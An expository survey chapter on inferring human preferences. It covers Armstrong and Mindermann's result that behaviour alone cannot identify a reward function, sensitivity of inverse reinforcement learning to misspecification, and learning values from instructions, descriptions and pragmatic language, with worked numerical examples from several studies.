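Every method described so far starts from an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a machine cannot replace this assumption with one learned from behaviour alone, however much behaviour it observes.

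### The planner and the reward function

The argument has three premises:

1. A person's behaviour depends on their reward function and on their planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour.
2. A machine can observe the behaviour, but not the planner or the reward function.
3. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour.

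Only the last premise needs a proof. A planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Such a planner is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule any of them out. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine has complete information about what the person would do in every situation.

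Suppose someone eats cake every day. At least three kinds of people would do this:

| Person | Reward from cake | Planner | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | Picks the best option | Buying cake |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 | Picks the worst option | Hiding the cake |
| Person with a fixed habit and no preferences | 0 | Eats cake whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |

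The Boltzmann-rational formula allows both of the first two explanations, because beta and the reward enter it only as a product. The person chooses cake with probability 0.88 if cake is worth 2 more than fruit and beta is 1, and also if cake is worth 2 less and beta is −1. Each day's choice is therefore equally likely under both explanations, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged. If a machine initially treats the cake-lover as 99 times as likely as the cake-hater, that ratio will still be 99 after it has watched the person choose cake for ten years.

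### Milder ambiguities

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matter less. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves a person's preferences in the same order, so it doesn't matter if a machine confuses these reward functions.

A machine may also have seen someone act in too few environments to tell what they value. Someone who walks to a bakery every day might want the cake or the walk. If they still walk there when they have cake at home, the walk must matter to them. In principle, watching a rational person in enough different environments settles all such questions.

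We can't expose an irrational planner in the same way by changing the environment. If we moved the bakery, raised its prices or put fruit on the table, the perfectly irrational cake-hater would still do whatever the cake-lover did.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could do if it knows only how a person behaves. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. Since no reward function can be ruled out from behaviour alone, that one may be the person's own.

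For example, suppose a machine must either serve cake or hide it, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1. Its regret is largest, at 2, when it picks an outcome worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin limits its average regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less. So without an assumption about the planner, even perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour can't guarantee lower regret than a coin toss. This result concerns only the worst case, which may be very unlikely.

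### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists also face countless explanations that fit their data, and they often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then construct three pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any person:

- a planner that always produces the person's behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything
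- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else

They call these pairs degenerate. In the cake example, the pairs correspond to the person with a fixed habit, the cake-lover, and the cake-hater. They are absurd when applied to a whole life. For instance, the pair with a reward of 1 implies that a person who misses a bus wanted to miss it.

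All three are nevertheless about as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Any pair that fits the person can generate their behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the behaviour with a few extra instructions.
2. A few more instructions turn a program for the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs.
3. So no pair that fits, including the true one, can be much simpler than the degenerate pairs. If the simplest takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200.

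Reversing the true pair of planner and reward function is also simple. It takes a minus sign in front of the reward function and a planner that removes the sign before planning. The behaviour is unchanged, but a machine that extracts the reversed reward function and maximises it will do the opposite of what the person wants.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as program length makes no difference, although for two of the degenerate pairs the proof requires a planner that can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a pair whose planner follows a fixed habit in half of all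 situations and acts greedily in the rest.

### What is proved and what is argued

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or running a planner on a reward function, need only short programs. This requirement is plausible for ordinary languages, but there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language, and they rely on intuition to judge what counts as "short".

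An explanation that is almost the simplest can still be far less probable than the simplest one. A simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so a difference of 20 bits favours the shorter one by about a million to one. If the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour uses their true planner and reward function, a machine with this prior would find them.

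Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the true pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, with three informal arguments. First, a believable account of a person has to specify how biased they are in every situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of each such effect, while the degenerate pairs imply trivial biases or none. Second, judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so choosing one account takes information that isn't in the behaviour. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour without finding one.

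None of this is conclusive. Human behaviour is enormously complex, so the true pair could be complex even if no simpler pair produces the same behaviour. The failure to find a simple method is also weak evidence, since physicists took centuries to find simple laws. Their theories have degenerate rivals too, such as a "law" that merely lists everything that happens, yet physicists still consider simplicity useful.

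However, physicists mostly use laws and starting conditions together, so two errors that always cancel rarely matter. A machine learning preferences separates the reward function from the planner, keeps the first and tries to improve on the second, so errors that cancelled in the person's behaviour no longer cancel in its own. And if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to a reward function, the shortest account of behaviour may not divide into these two parts.

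The formal result is thus weaker than the paper's title suggests. It proves that simplicity can't favour the true pair by a wide margin, but not that the simplest pair is wrong. That is still a good reason not to rely on simplicity, since how the leading candidates rank could depend on details of the programming language.

### Whether the missing assumptions are normative

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation can't supply. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that no set of facts implies what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes this further, arguing that records of choices, rankings and corrections only describe people, so no number of them can settle what a machine ought to value. It also rejects the reply that designers can assume a normative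 framework and use data to fill in the details. It counts even the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function as a normative commitment.

The comparison with Hume conflates two questions. One is what someone wants, which is arguably a psychological fact even if behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. The other is whether a machine should give it to them, which is a moral question. The theorem concerns the first question, which evidence from inside a person's head might help answer.

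Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, and her opponent Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. If we could see that Alice computes her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would have to know which process in her brain represents her chance of winning, which again requires an assumption about what brain processes mean.

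In practice, few people would dispute that people choose what they want more often than what they hate, and this assumption is enough to rule out a perfectly irrational person who hates cake but always chooses it. Ordinary cases are harder. Someone who eats cake every afternoon may enjoy it and be content, or may want to lose weight and keep giving in. Both are familiar, and a machine that serves one of them well will serve the other badly.

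### What an assumption about the planner buys

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that if a person is exactly Boltzmann-rational with a positive beta and data are unlimited, a machine that assumes this learns a reward function that ranks every possible policy in the same order as the person's own. A wrong value of beta then does no harm, because it only rescales the rewards. With little data, the value of beta still matters, as the comparison of two paths round a rug showed.

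Other errors can matter however small they are. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. If the machine is slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, the distance between the reward function it infers and the true one can be about 0.5, which means the two are almost unrelated.

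Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90 but the machine assumes 0.91. The machine then can't rule out a reward function that adds three terms to the true rewards: 910 for entering the kitchen, −90 for each further step there and −1,000 for leaving. If the person leaves after one step, a machine using 0.91 discounts the penalty for leaving to 910, so the visit adds nothing. With the person's real factor of 0.90, the penalty is discounted to only 900, so every such visit gains 10, which would outweigh a reward of 1 for a slice of cake.

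Few people have such a reward function, so restricting the candidates to plausible ones might exclude it. This would help only if the true reward function stayed among the candidates. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that even a correct model of the person may leave too much ambiguity to guarantee that the machine behaves well in an environment that works differently from the one where it learned.

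Random error is also a poor model of someone who makes the same mistake every day. Suppose cake is worth 1 more than fruit to people who prefer cake and 1 less to everyone else. With beta = 1, seeing a person choose cake on five afternoons raises the machine's probability that they prefer cake from 0.50 to 0.99. If the machine correctly modelled the person as giving in to any temptation within reach, the probability would stay at 0.50. Seeing the person take a longer road in the morning to avoid the bakery would be much better evidence of what they prefer.

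Researchers have built several biases into IRL in this way. Skalse and Abate recount that Evans and colleagues modelled people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, and that Singh and colleagues modelled different attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of human bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. For example, a machine that attributes weakness of will to someone who eats cake because they enjoy it will ignore some of its best evidence of what that person values.

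People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) compare two assumptions about such a person. The weaker is that their average regret shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that it is whatever the person chose last. The paper proves that no method is guaranteed to learn more, such as how much the person likes the other options. For example, if someone ends up watching only thrillers, their choices no longer show whether they prefer comedies or documentaries.

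The stronger assumption is that the person's own estimates of the rewards become accurate but their choices remain Boltzmann-rational. An observer can then infer the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the person makes each choice. With beta = 1, a viewer who settles into choosing thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and documentaries 9% values thrillers about 1 point more than comedies, and comedies about 1 point more than documentaries. The observer can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same viewing record, depending on whether they take the comedies for mistakes of a known kind or for leftover experiments.

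Inconsistent choices may not be mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people who have several standards and no fixed way of trading them off. One job may be better for someone's career and another better for their family, with neither better overall. If a survey forces them to choose, they may pick one job today and the other tomorrow. A Boltzmann-rational model would treat this as random error between two jobs of nearly equal value, even though the person is fully rational.

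### Recovering goals despite false beliefs

A person who wants the right thing may still choose badly because they are wrong about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a machine can sometimes still infer the person's goal, in a setting where people compare short clips of a robot's behaviour.

In one example, a robot should reach some treasure as fast as possible, and each step incurs a penalty of 1. Clip A shows the robot taking one step and ending at the left edge of the grid. Clip B shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Someone may still prefer clip A if they falsely believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. A machine that assumes the person understands the grid would infer that they value the left edge for its own sake.

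Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that people score a clip by

r(s_0, a_0) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here r is the reward for each state and action in the clip, and V(s_T) is how well the person expects things to go from the clip's final state. Beliefs about what happens after the clip, including false ones, affect only V. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the choice between them depends only on r. When the clips end in different states, a machine can still separate r from V by fitting them together over many comparisons.

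This provably works if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They may be wrong about that future, but they must rely on the same picture of how the world works in every choice, and where the robot starts must have no permanent effect. Any r and V that reproduce the person's preferences between clips then contain a reward function that ranks complete futures as the person does.

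In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one of them believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The machine recovered the shared goal from either person's choices between clips. When the clips were three steps long and ended in different places, the machine needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. At five seconds per comparison, that would take a real person about 21 hours. The machine learned faster when all the clips ended in the same place.

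This result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it relies on an assumption about the planner. The person may be wrong about the world but must choose the clip they prefer more than half the time. Someone who always chose the clip they liked less would lead the machine to infer the exact opposite of their reward function. The method can also infer the wrong goal if people judge each step by how close it comes to the move they wrongly believe is best.

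Even so, the assumption is weaker than the one IRL usually needs. Marklund and Van Roy suggest this is because the clips show outcomes as well as actions, so people can judge to some extent whether the robot is achieving what they want.

### Inferring values from other values

Assumptions about how a person's values fit together can also help a machine interpret behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If a machine already has information that Ben hates anchovies, the better explanation is that he misread the label.

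The same approach applies to choices nobody has seen a person make. Most people have never had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, but we can infer it from their wish to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx argues that many values are instrumental in this way, and that an ordinary utility function leaves out the connection because it records how much someone values an outcome but not why. He proposes calculating an outcome's value as how much the person values it for its own sake plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value.

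For example, suppose having flu is worth −100 to someone, and they value vaccination only as a way to avoid it. If they believe vaccination cuts their risk from 20% to 5%, it is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to them. If they believe it does nothing, it is worth 0, though they dislike flu just as much.

This structure alone doesn't escape the theorem, because reversing the sign of everything a person values for its own sake also reverses all their instrumental values, and the new set is just as coherent. But a few assumptions can support many inferences. Once a machine can assume that someone dislikes being ill, for example, it can work out what they probably think of vaccines, scorpions and disasters that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula rather than an experiment, and leaves open what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone smokes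 because they think it is harmless.

### Whether speech escapes the argument

A machine could ask people what they want instead of guessing. LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. Even if it is necessary, it may not be sufficient. What people say is also behaviour, and the machine in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already knows everything the person would say in every situation, so asking would tell it nothing new.

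A smoker who says "I want to quit" may mean it, may be trying to please a doctor, may be repeating something they say every January, or may be sincere but wrong about themselves. In each case, some combination of planner and reward function produces the same words.

How much the machine can learn from the words therefore depends on what it assumes about sincerity. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that the smoker wants to quit, and assumes that someone who wants to quit would say so with probability 0.8. If someone who doesn't want to quit would still say it to a doctor with probability 0.6, hearing it said to a doctor raises the machine's estimate only to 0.57. If they would say it to a fellow smoker with probability 0.1, hearing it said to a fellow smoker raises the estimate to 0.89. Neither figure allows for people who misjudge what they want, and repeating the sentence doesn't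 correct for that.

Speech is still unusually informative once a machine can assume that people are mostly honest and know themselves fairly well. Ben can say "I thought it was tuna", which separates his goal from his belief. The person who eats cake every afternoon can say "I wish I could stop", which gives the machine reason to count eating the cake as a failure of the planner. The rest of their behaviour leaves both points unsettled. Such remarks aren't conclusive, however, because people's judgements of their own values and rationality can change with the wording of the question.

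### What people assume about one another

The same theorem applies when people interpret each other, yet they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They don't list these assumptions, but there are some obvious candidates. We generally assume that pain is bad for the person who feels it, that people who regret a choice probably made a mistake, and that what someone decides calmly reflects their wishes better than what they do in a rage.

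Such assumptions are difficult to check by testing how well they predict behaviour. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts attributing preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and goals in order to predict what it will do. According to the paper, we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them. The cake-lover and the cake-hater lead to identical predictions, so a machine could predict someone's behaviour perfectly and still not know how to help them.

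A machine could learn these assumptions from people's judgements of one another, for instance by studying which choices they describe as mistakes. Its designers would still have to decide that these judgements are a good guide to what people want, and choose whose to follow when they conflict. Friends who see someone eat cake every day may consider it a harmless pleasure, while a doctor who sees the same behaviour may consider it a lapse.

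## Learning values from instructions and descriptions

People can use words to direct a machine in two ways. An instruction names an action, such as "get the fried noodles". A description states part of the reward function, such as "spicy food is bad for me". If the speaker is honest, both are evidence of what they want, but a description usually carries over better to new situations.

Suppose a robot fetches someone's lunch and knows that only two features of a dish matter, whether it is spicy and whether it is fried. Each feature may add a point, take one away or make no difference, so there are nine possible reward functions. Today's menu has mild fried noodles, mild soup and spicy soup. The person dislikes spice and doesn't care about frying, so the two mild dishes are equally good.

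If they say "get the fried noodles", the robot can infer that nothing else on the menu is better. That leaves five reward functions, which disagree about tomorrow's spicy fried rice:

| Points for spicy | Points for fried | Value of spicy fried rice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The average is 0.4. If the only alternative tomorrow is mild soup, worth 0, the robot will bring the rice, and the person will lose a point.

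If they say "spicy food is bad for me" instead, only the three reward functions with −1 for spice remain. The robot brings one of the mild dishes today. Tomorrow it brings the soup, because the rice is worth −2, −1 or 0 and so can't be better than the soup. But the instruction would work better today for someone who also liked fried food. It would get them the noodles, while the description would leave the robot to choose at random between the noodles and the mild soup.

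### How far ahead the speaker is looking

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when a helpful speaker should use instructions and when to use descriptions. In their example, a guide advises a tourist picking mushrooms. At each patch, the tourist sees three of nine kinds of mushroom and picks one. This is a contextual bandit, a series of choices in which one choice doesn't affect the options in the next, so the tourist has to learn the reward function but never has to plan ahead.

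Green adds 2 points to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red and solid mushrooms get nothing for those features. The guide knows all this but sees only the first patch, and can say only one thing. The number of patches where the tourist will use the advice is the speaker's horizon, H. The guide values an utterance at

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a future patch

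A literal tourist who hears an instruction picks the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A literal tourist who hears a description favours or avoids mushrooms with that feature, and is Boltzmann-rational with beta = 3. Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. Three pieces of advice would then earn this much per patch:

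| The guide's advice | This patch (H = 1) | Average future patch | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best when there is only one patch to visit. With two patches, the guide should describe a feature that matters in the current patch, and with four, the guide should describe green mushrooms, even though the current patch has none. Sumers and colleagues' simulations of all 84 possible patches show the same general shift from instructions to descriptions as the number of patches to visit increases. Instructions become more useful when a patch has more mushrooms, because describing one feature is then less likely to identify the best mushroom.

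The model also predicts that guides will exaggerate. "Spots are worth 2" is false, but it would raise the reward in this patch from 0.77 to 0.99, because the tourist would choose the spotted mushroom more reliably.

### A listener who infers the horizon

To infer the reward function from the advice, a listener needs some idea of the speaker's horizon. If the guide is thinking only of this patch, "take the spotted red one" means that the spotted red mushroom is better than the two beside it. If the guide is thinking of many patches, the advice suggests that spotted red mushrooms are good in general. Assuming the wrong horizon is the kind of misspecification that led Milli and Dragan to recommend literal machines.

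Sumers and colleagues propose a pragmatic listener that infers both at once:

P(theta | u, s) ∝ sum over H of P(u | theta, s, H) × P(H) × P(theta)

Here u is the utterance and s is the patch the speaker can see. The listener considers every horizon and gives more weight to those that make the utterance likely.

The form of the advice is evidence of how many patches the tourist will visit. Suppose guides give instructions rather than descriptions 80% of the time when the tourist will visit one patch and 30% of the time when the tourist will visit four. If both horizons are equally likely at first, an instruction raises the probability of the short one to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73, and a description lowers it to 0.22. The listener will therefore generalise more cautiously from an instruction than from a description.

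### What human guides chose to say

Sumers and colleagues tested the model with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists and produced 2,772 utterances in all. Each tourist would visit one, two or four patches. The guides knew what every feature was worth, chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never saw what the tourists did with their advice. All but a few used both kinds of language. They preferred instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions otherwise, as the model predicts.

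The researchers then gave these utterances to several simulated listeners. The table's second column shows the average reward each listener earned per future patch using only the advice, where a perfect listener would earn 1.75. The third shows the total reward lost over 25 choices by a learner that starts with the advice and then learns from experience.

| Listener | Reward per future patch | Reward lost over 25 choices |
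|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |

The listener that inferred the speaker's horizon from advice alone did slightly better than the one that was given it. People evidently don't follow the theory exactly, even when an experimenter sets their horizon. For example, someone advising a tourist who will visit four patches may still think mostly about the first.

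All of the benefit came from instructions. Compared with the literal listener, the one that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more per patch after an instruction but 0.07 less after a description. It probably did worse on descriptions because people almost always told the truth, whereas the model was built on the assumption that they would exaggerate when it would help. When told "spots are worth 1", the pragmatic listener gave substantial weight to the possibility that they were worth 2. These figures imply that a simpler listener, which reasoned about instructions but interpreted descriptions literally, would have averaged about 0.97, more than any listener in the table.

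Literal obedience caused a different problem. In 57% of cases, the instruction was for something other than the best kind of mushroom, presumably because the best kind wasn't in the patch. A literal learner told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them even after learning from experience that spotted green ones were probably better.

The menus made this an easy test of language because the guides could not say anything ambiguous and the listeners knew exactly what each message meant.

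### What a request reveals about its reasons

Outside such experiments, many requests are partly instructions and partly descriptions. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" picks out a flight and also hints at why the person wants it. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that uses both kinds of evidence. It gives an utterance u the probability

P(u | theta, options) = alpha × P(u as a way to pick out the best option) + (1 − alpha) × P(u as a description of theta)

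Lin and colleagues call alpha the speaker's nearsightedness, because it measures how much the speaker cares about getting the right option now compared with helping the listener choose well later.

Suppose the only JetBlue flight on offer is also the most expensive. One traveller wants it because they like JetBlue, and another because they like expensive flights. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify it equally well, so a traveller who only wants to identify the flight says "JetBlue" half the time, whatever their taste. If the travellers want to describe their taste, the first says "JetBlue" 90% of the time and the second says it 10% of the time.

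If alpha is 1, the machine treats the words only as a command, and its belief that the person likes JetBlue stays at 0.50. If alpha is 0, the belief rises to 0.90. If alpha is 0.5, the value Lin and colleagues used, the two travellers would say "JetBlue" with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, so the belief rises to 0.70. An alpha of 0.5 allows for the possibility that "JetBlue" was only a convenient label.

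To test the model on real language, Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a flight-booking game. One player, the user, received preferences over eight flight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. The other, the assistant, had to book the best of three flights. In the first round, the user described the flight they wanted in their own words. Each later round had three new flights, and the assistant could guess or ask for another description. Both players lost points for wrong guesses and earned more for right guesses made without help, so the user had a reason to reveal preferences that would be useful later.

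The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Lin and colleagues tested three versions of the model on 91 of these games, by checking how often the preferences it inferred picked out the best flight from 1,000 random sets of three:

| Model | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Treats the utterance only as a command | 52.8% |
| Treats the utterance only as a description | 57.8% |
| Combines both | 59.1% |

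Random guessing would score 33%, and a model that knew three of the eight preferences perfectly would score 60.2%. The combined model scored 6.3 percentage points higher than a model that treated the words only as a command. A model that treated them only as a description already gained 5 of those points, so the choice of flight added little.

The choice of flight mattered more as a game went on. People tended to repeat their strongest preferences, so later utterances added less, while each new choice still gave some evidence about every feature. The best value of alpha also varied between utterances. Someone who wrote that they would never fly Delta or American was mostly describing their preferences, but "the cheaper the better" revealed less than the choice of flight did. An idealised model that always used the better of the two readings would have scored 62.9%.

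These scores may be too high for ordinary users, because the 91 test games were those in which the players had communicated best. The language models were much weaker than current ones. They identified the flight the user was asking for only 74% of the time, and these mistakes caused some of the errors about preferences.

### Combining words with actions

In the flight game, the machine had to infer the choice from the words. A machine that can also see what people do can use their actions to resolve ambiguities in the words. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a person and a robot work together to reach one of four coloured gems, and may need keys to open coloured doors. An observer has to work out which gem they are after.

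The observer treats the two players as a single team with one plan, which avoids having to model what each player thinks the other knows. For each gem g, it calculates the team's best plan and then applies

P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(u | plan for g) × P(actions | plan for g)

The team's actions are Boltzmann-rational. To estimate the probability of the words, the model picks out the steps of the plan that the robot would need to be told about, such as unlocking a door. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, then gives the probability that someone would request those steps in those words.

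In one example, a person wants a gem and can reach the green one without help. The red gem is nearer a red door, and the blue and yellow gems are nearer a blue one. The person asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Someone who wanted the green gem wouldn't need help, and someone who wanted the red gem would ask about the red door. So the person wants the blue or yellow gem, and their later movements show which.

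Ying and colleagues compared the model with 120 people across 20 such scenes. The table shows the average probability given to the correct gem:

| Observer | Before any movement | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without it | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

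The instruction mainly helped the model reach its judgements sooner, which matters to a robot that has to help before the task is over. By the end of the task, the actions alone were almost as informative. The model's judgements also followed people's closely, with a correlation of 0.97 when both had the instruction. But Ying and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, and the players mostly acted efficiently. The researchers noticed that the model could go wrong if, for example, the person stood idle for a few extra steps.

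### What speakers leave unsaid

Even people who try to explain their preferences fully leave a lot out. One player in the flight game asked for "one stop that is short" without saying how short. Others gave their views on several airlines without saying how they would weigh airline against price. Suppose someone says they like JetBlue and cheap flights, and the JetBlue flight costs $40 more than the alternative. They might be willing to pay $20 extra for JetBlue, or $60, so their description doesn't determine which flight to book.

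Many descriptions also have exceptions that nobody mentions. The person who says "spicy food is bad for me" may happily eat their mother's curry. In both the mushroom and the flight models, each feature has a fixed value that doesn't depend on the others, so a machine using them can't represent this exception even if someone explains it. A designer could add a feature for the mother's curry, but would have to know about the exception first.

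A speaker may also rely on context that the machine lacks. An assistant that wasn't there last time can't tell what "Book the usual" means. Sterken and Kirkpatrick call an AI system conversationally aligned if it follows human norms for handling context and common ground, the information that people in a conversation take for granted. They treat this as a separate form of alignment. A system could fail at it even with the right reward function, for instance by booking someone's family holiday using a preference they expressed while booking a business trip.

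Speakers can also be wrong about what the listener knows. Ying and colleagues' observer assumes that people request every important step the robot has to take. If someone needs both doors open but thinks the robot already knows about the red one, they may mention only the blue one. The observer counts their silence about the red door as evidence against any goal that requires opening it. The machine could clear this up by asking a question, but it would first have to detect that it might have misunderstood.

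### Whether value alignment needs language

Despite these problems, language can convey things that other signals can't easily convey. A guide can warn a tourist about a poisonous mushroom that neither of them has seen and that nobody should pick as a demonstration. LaCroix's claim that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication goes further. An earlier version of the argument for it, in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), runs roughly as follows:

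1. Value alignment has the structure of a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another.
2. Such problems arise mainly because one party has information that the other lacks.
3. Solving them requires some way to transfer information, and more complex information requires a more powerful way.
4. Language is uniquely powerful in this respect.
5. Sufficiently complex problems of value alignment therefore require language.

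LaCroix also argues by analogy with early AI, when researchers tried to capture intelligence in explicit symbols and rules. That approach failed because the rules were too rigid, and LaCroix considers a fixed objective function rigid in the same way.

The fourth step is the most open to objection. Even if language is the best way to transfer complex information, it need not be the only way. In Larian and colleagues' simulations, for example, comparisons also ruled out many reward functions when there were enough comparisons. A person could in principle teach a machine to avoid spicy food by choosing between pairs of dishes, though this would be slow and someone would have to think of the right pairs.

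LaCroix could reply that nobody has time to convey human values this way. That is probably true, but it makes language necessary only in practice, and only while other methods remain too slow. The arguments better support a weaker claim that LaCroix offers as a minimum, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for aligning values.

LaCroix also concedes that information alone can't cause an agent to act. A machine might understand "spicy food is bad for me" perfectly and still bring the speaker curry if its training gave it some other objective. This matters more now that machines can converse fluently, since that ability could largely solve the information problem without solving the motivation problem.

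Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) distinguish weak from strong value alignment. Strong alignment requires a system to understand and reason about people's intentions and their ability to bring about the effects they want. On this view, a fluent language model could answer questions about values acceptably without being strongly aligned.

### How well language models grasp unstated meaning

Language models from 2025 and 2026 do fairly well on short written tests of implied meaning. If someone invited to dinner replies "I have to work", a model has to recognise that the answer is no. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, developed a way for a model to train itself to make such inferences:

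1. The model writes short scenes with an implied meaning, a question about each and a correct answer, then discards the half it is least confident in.
2. It answers the questions with a prompt that asks it to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. This is the reasoning behind the warm and hot coffee example.
3. The model trains on the answers it judges correct, but without the prompt, so that it learns to make the comparison unasked.
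4. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for further correct answers, again with the model as the judge.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Test | What it covers | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | Several kinds of implied meaning | 81.7 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Ludwig | Indirect answers that mean yes or no | 82.7 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
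| MetoQA | Words that stand for something related, such as a dish for the customer who ordered it | 71.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Training raised Qwen3-14B's average by 5.5 points, to about the human level. Models from two other families, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, gained 5.3 and 6.7 points on average. When Park and colleagues replaced the comparison in the second step with a general request to think about the implied meaning, Qwen3-14B gained only about 3 points. Thinking about alternatives therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement, and practice on self-written examples for the rest.

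In an analysis of the Qwen3 models' mistakes on PragMega, training reduced overly literal readings from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22. It did not reduce the number of inferences that the text didn't support. A machine that made such inferences about a person's wishes would attribute preferences to them that they never expressed. The tests are also only in English, and they give the model everything it needs in a short text.

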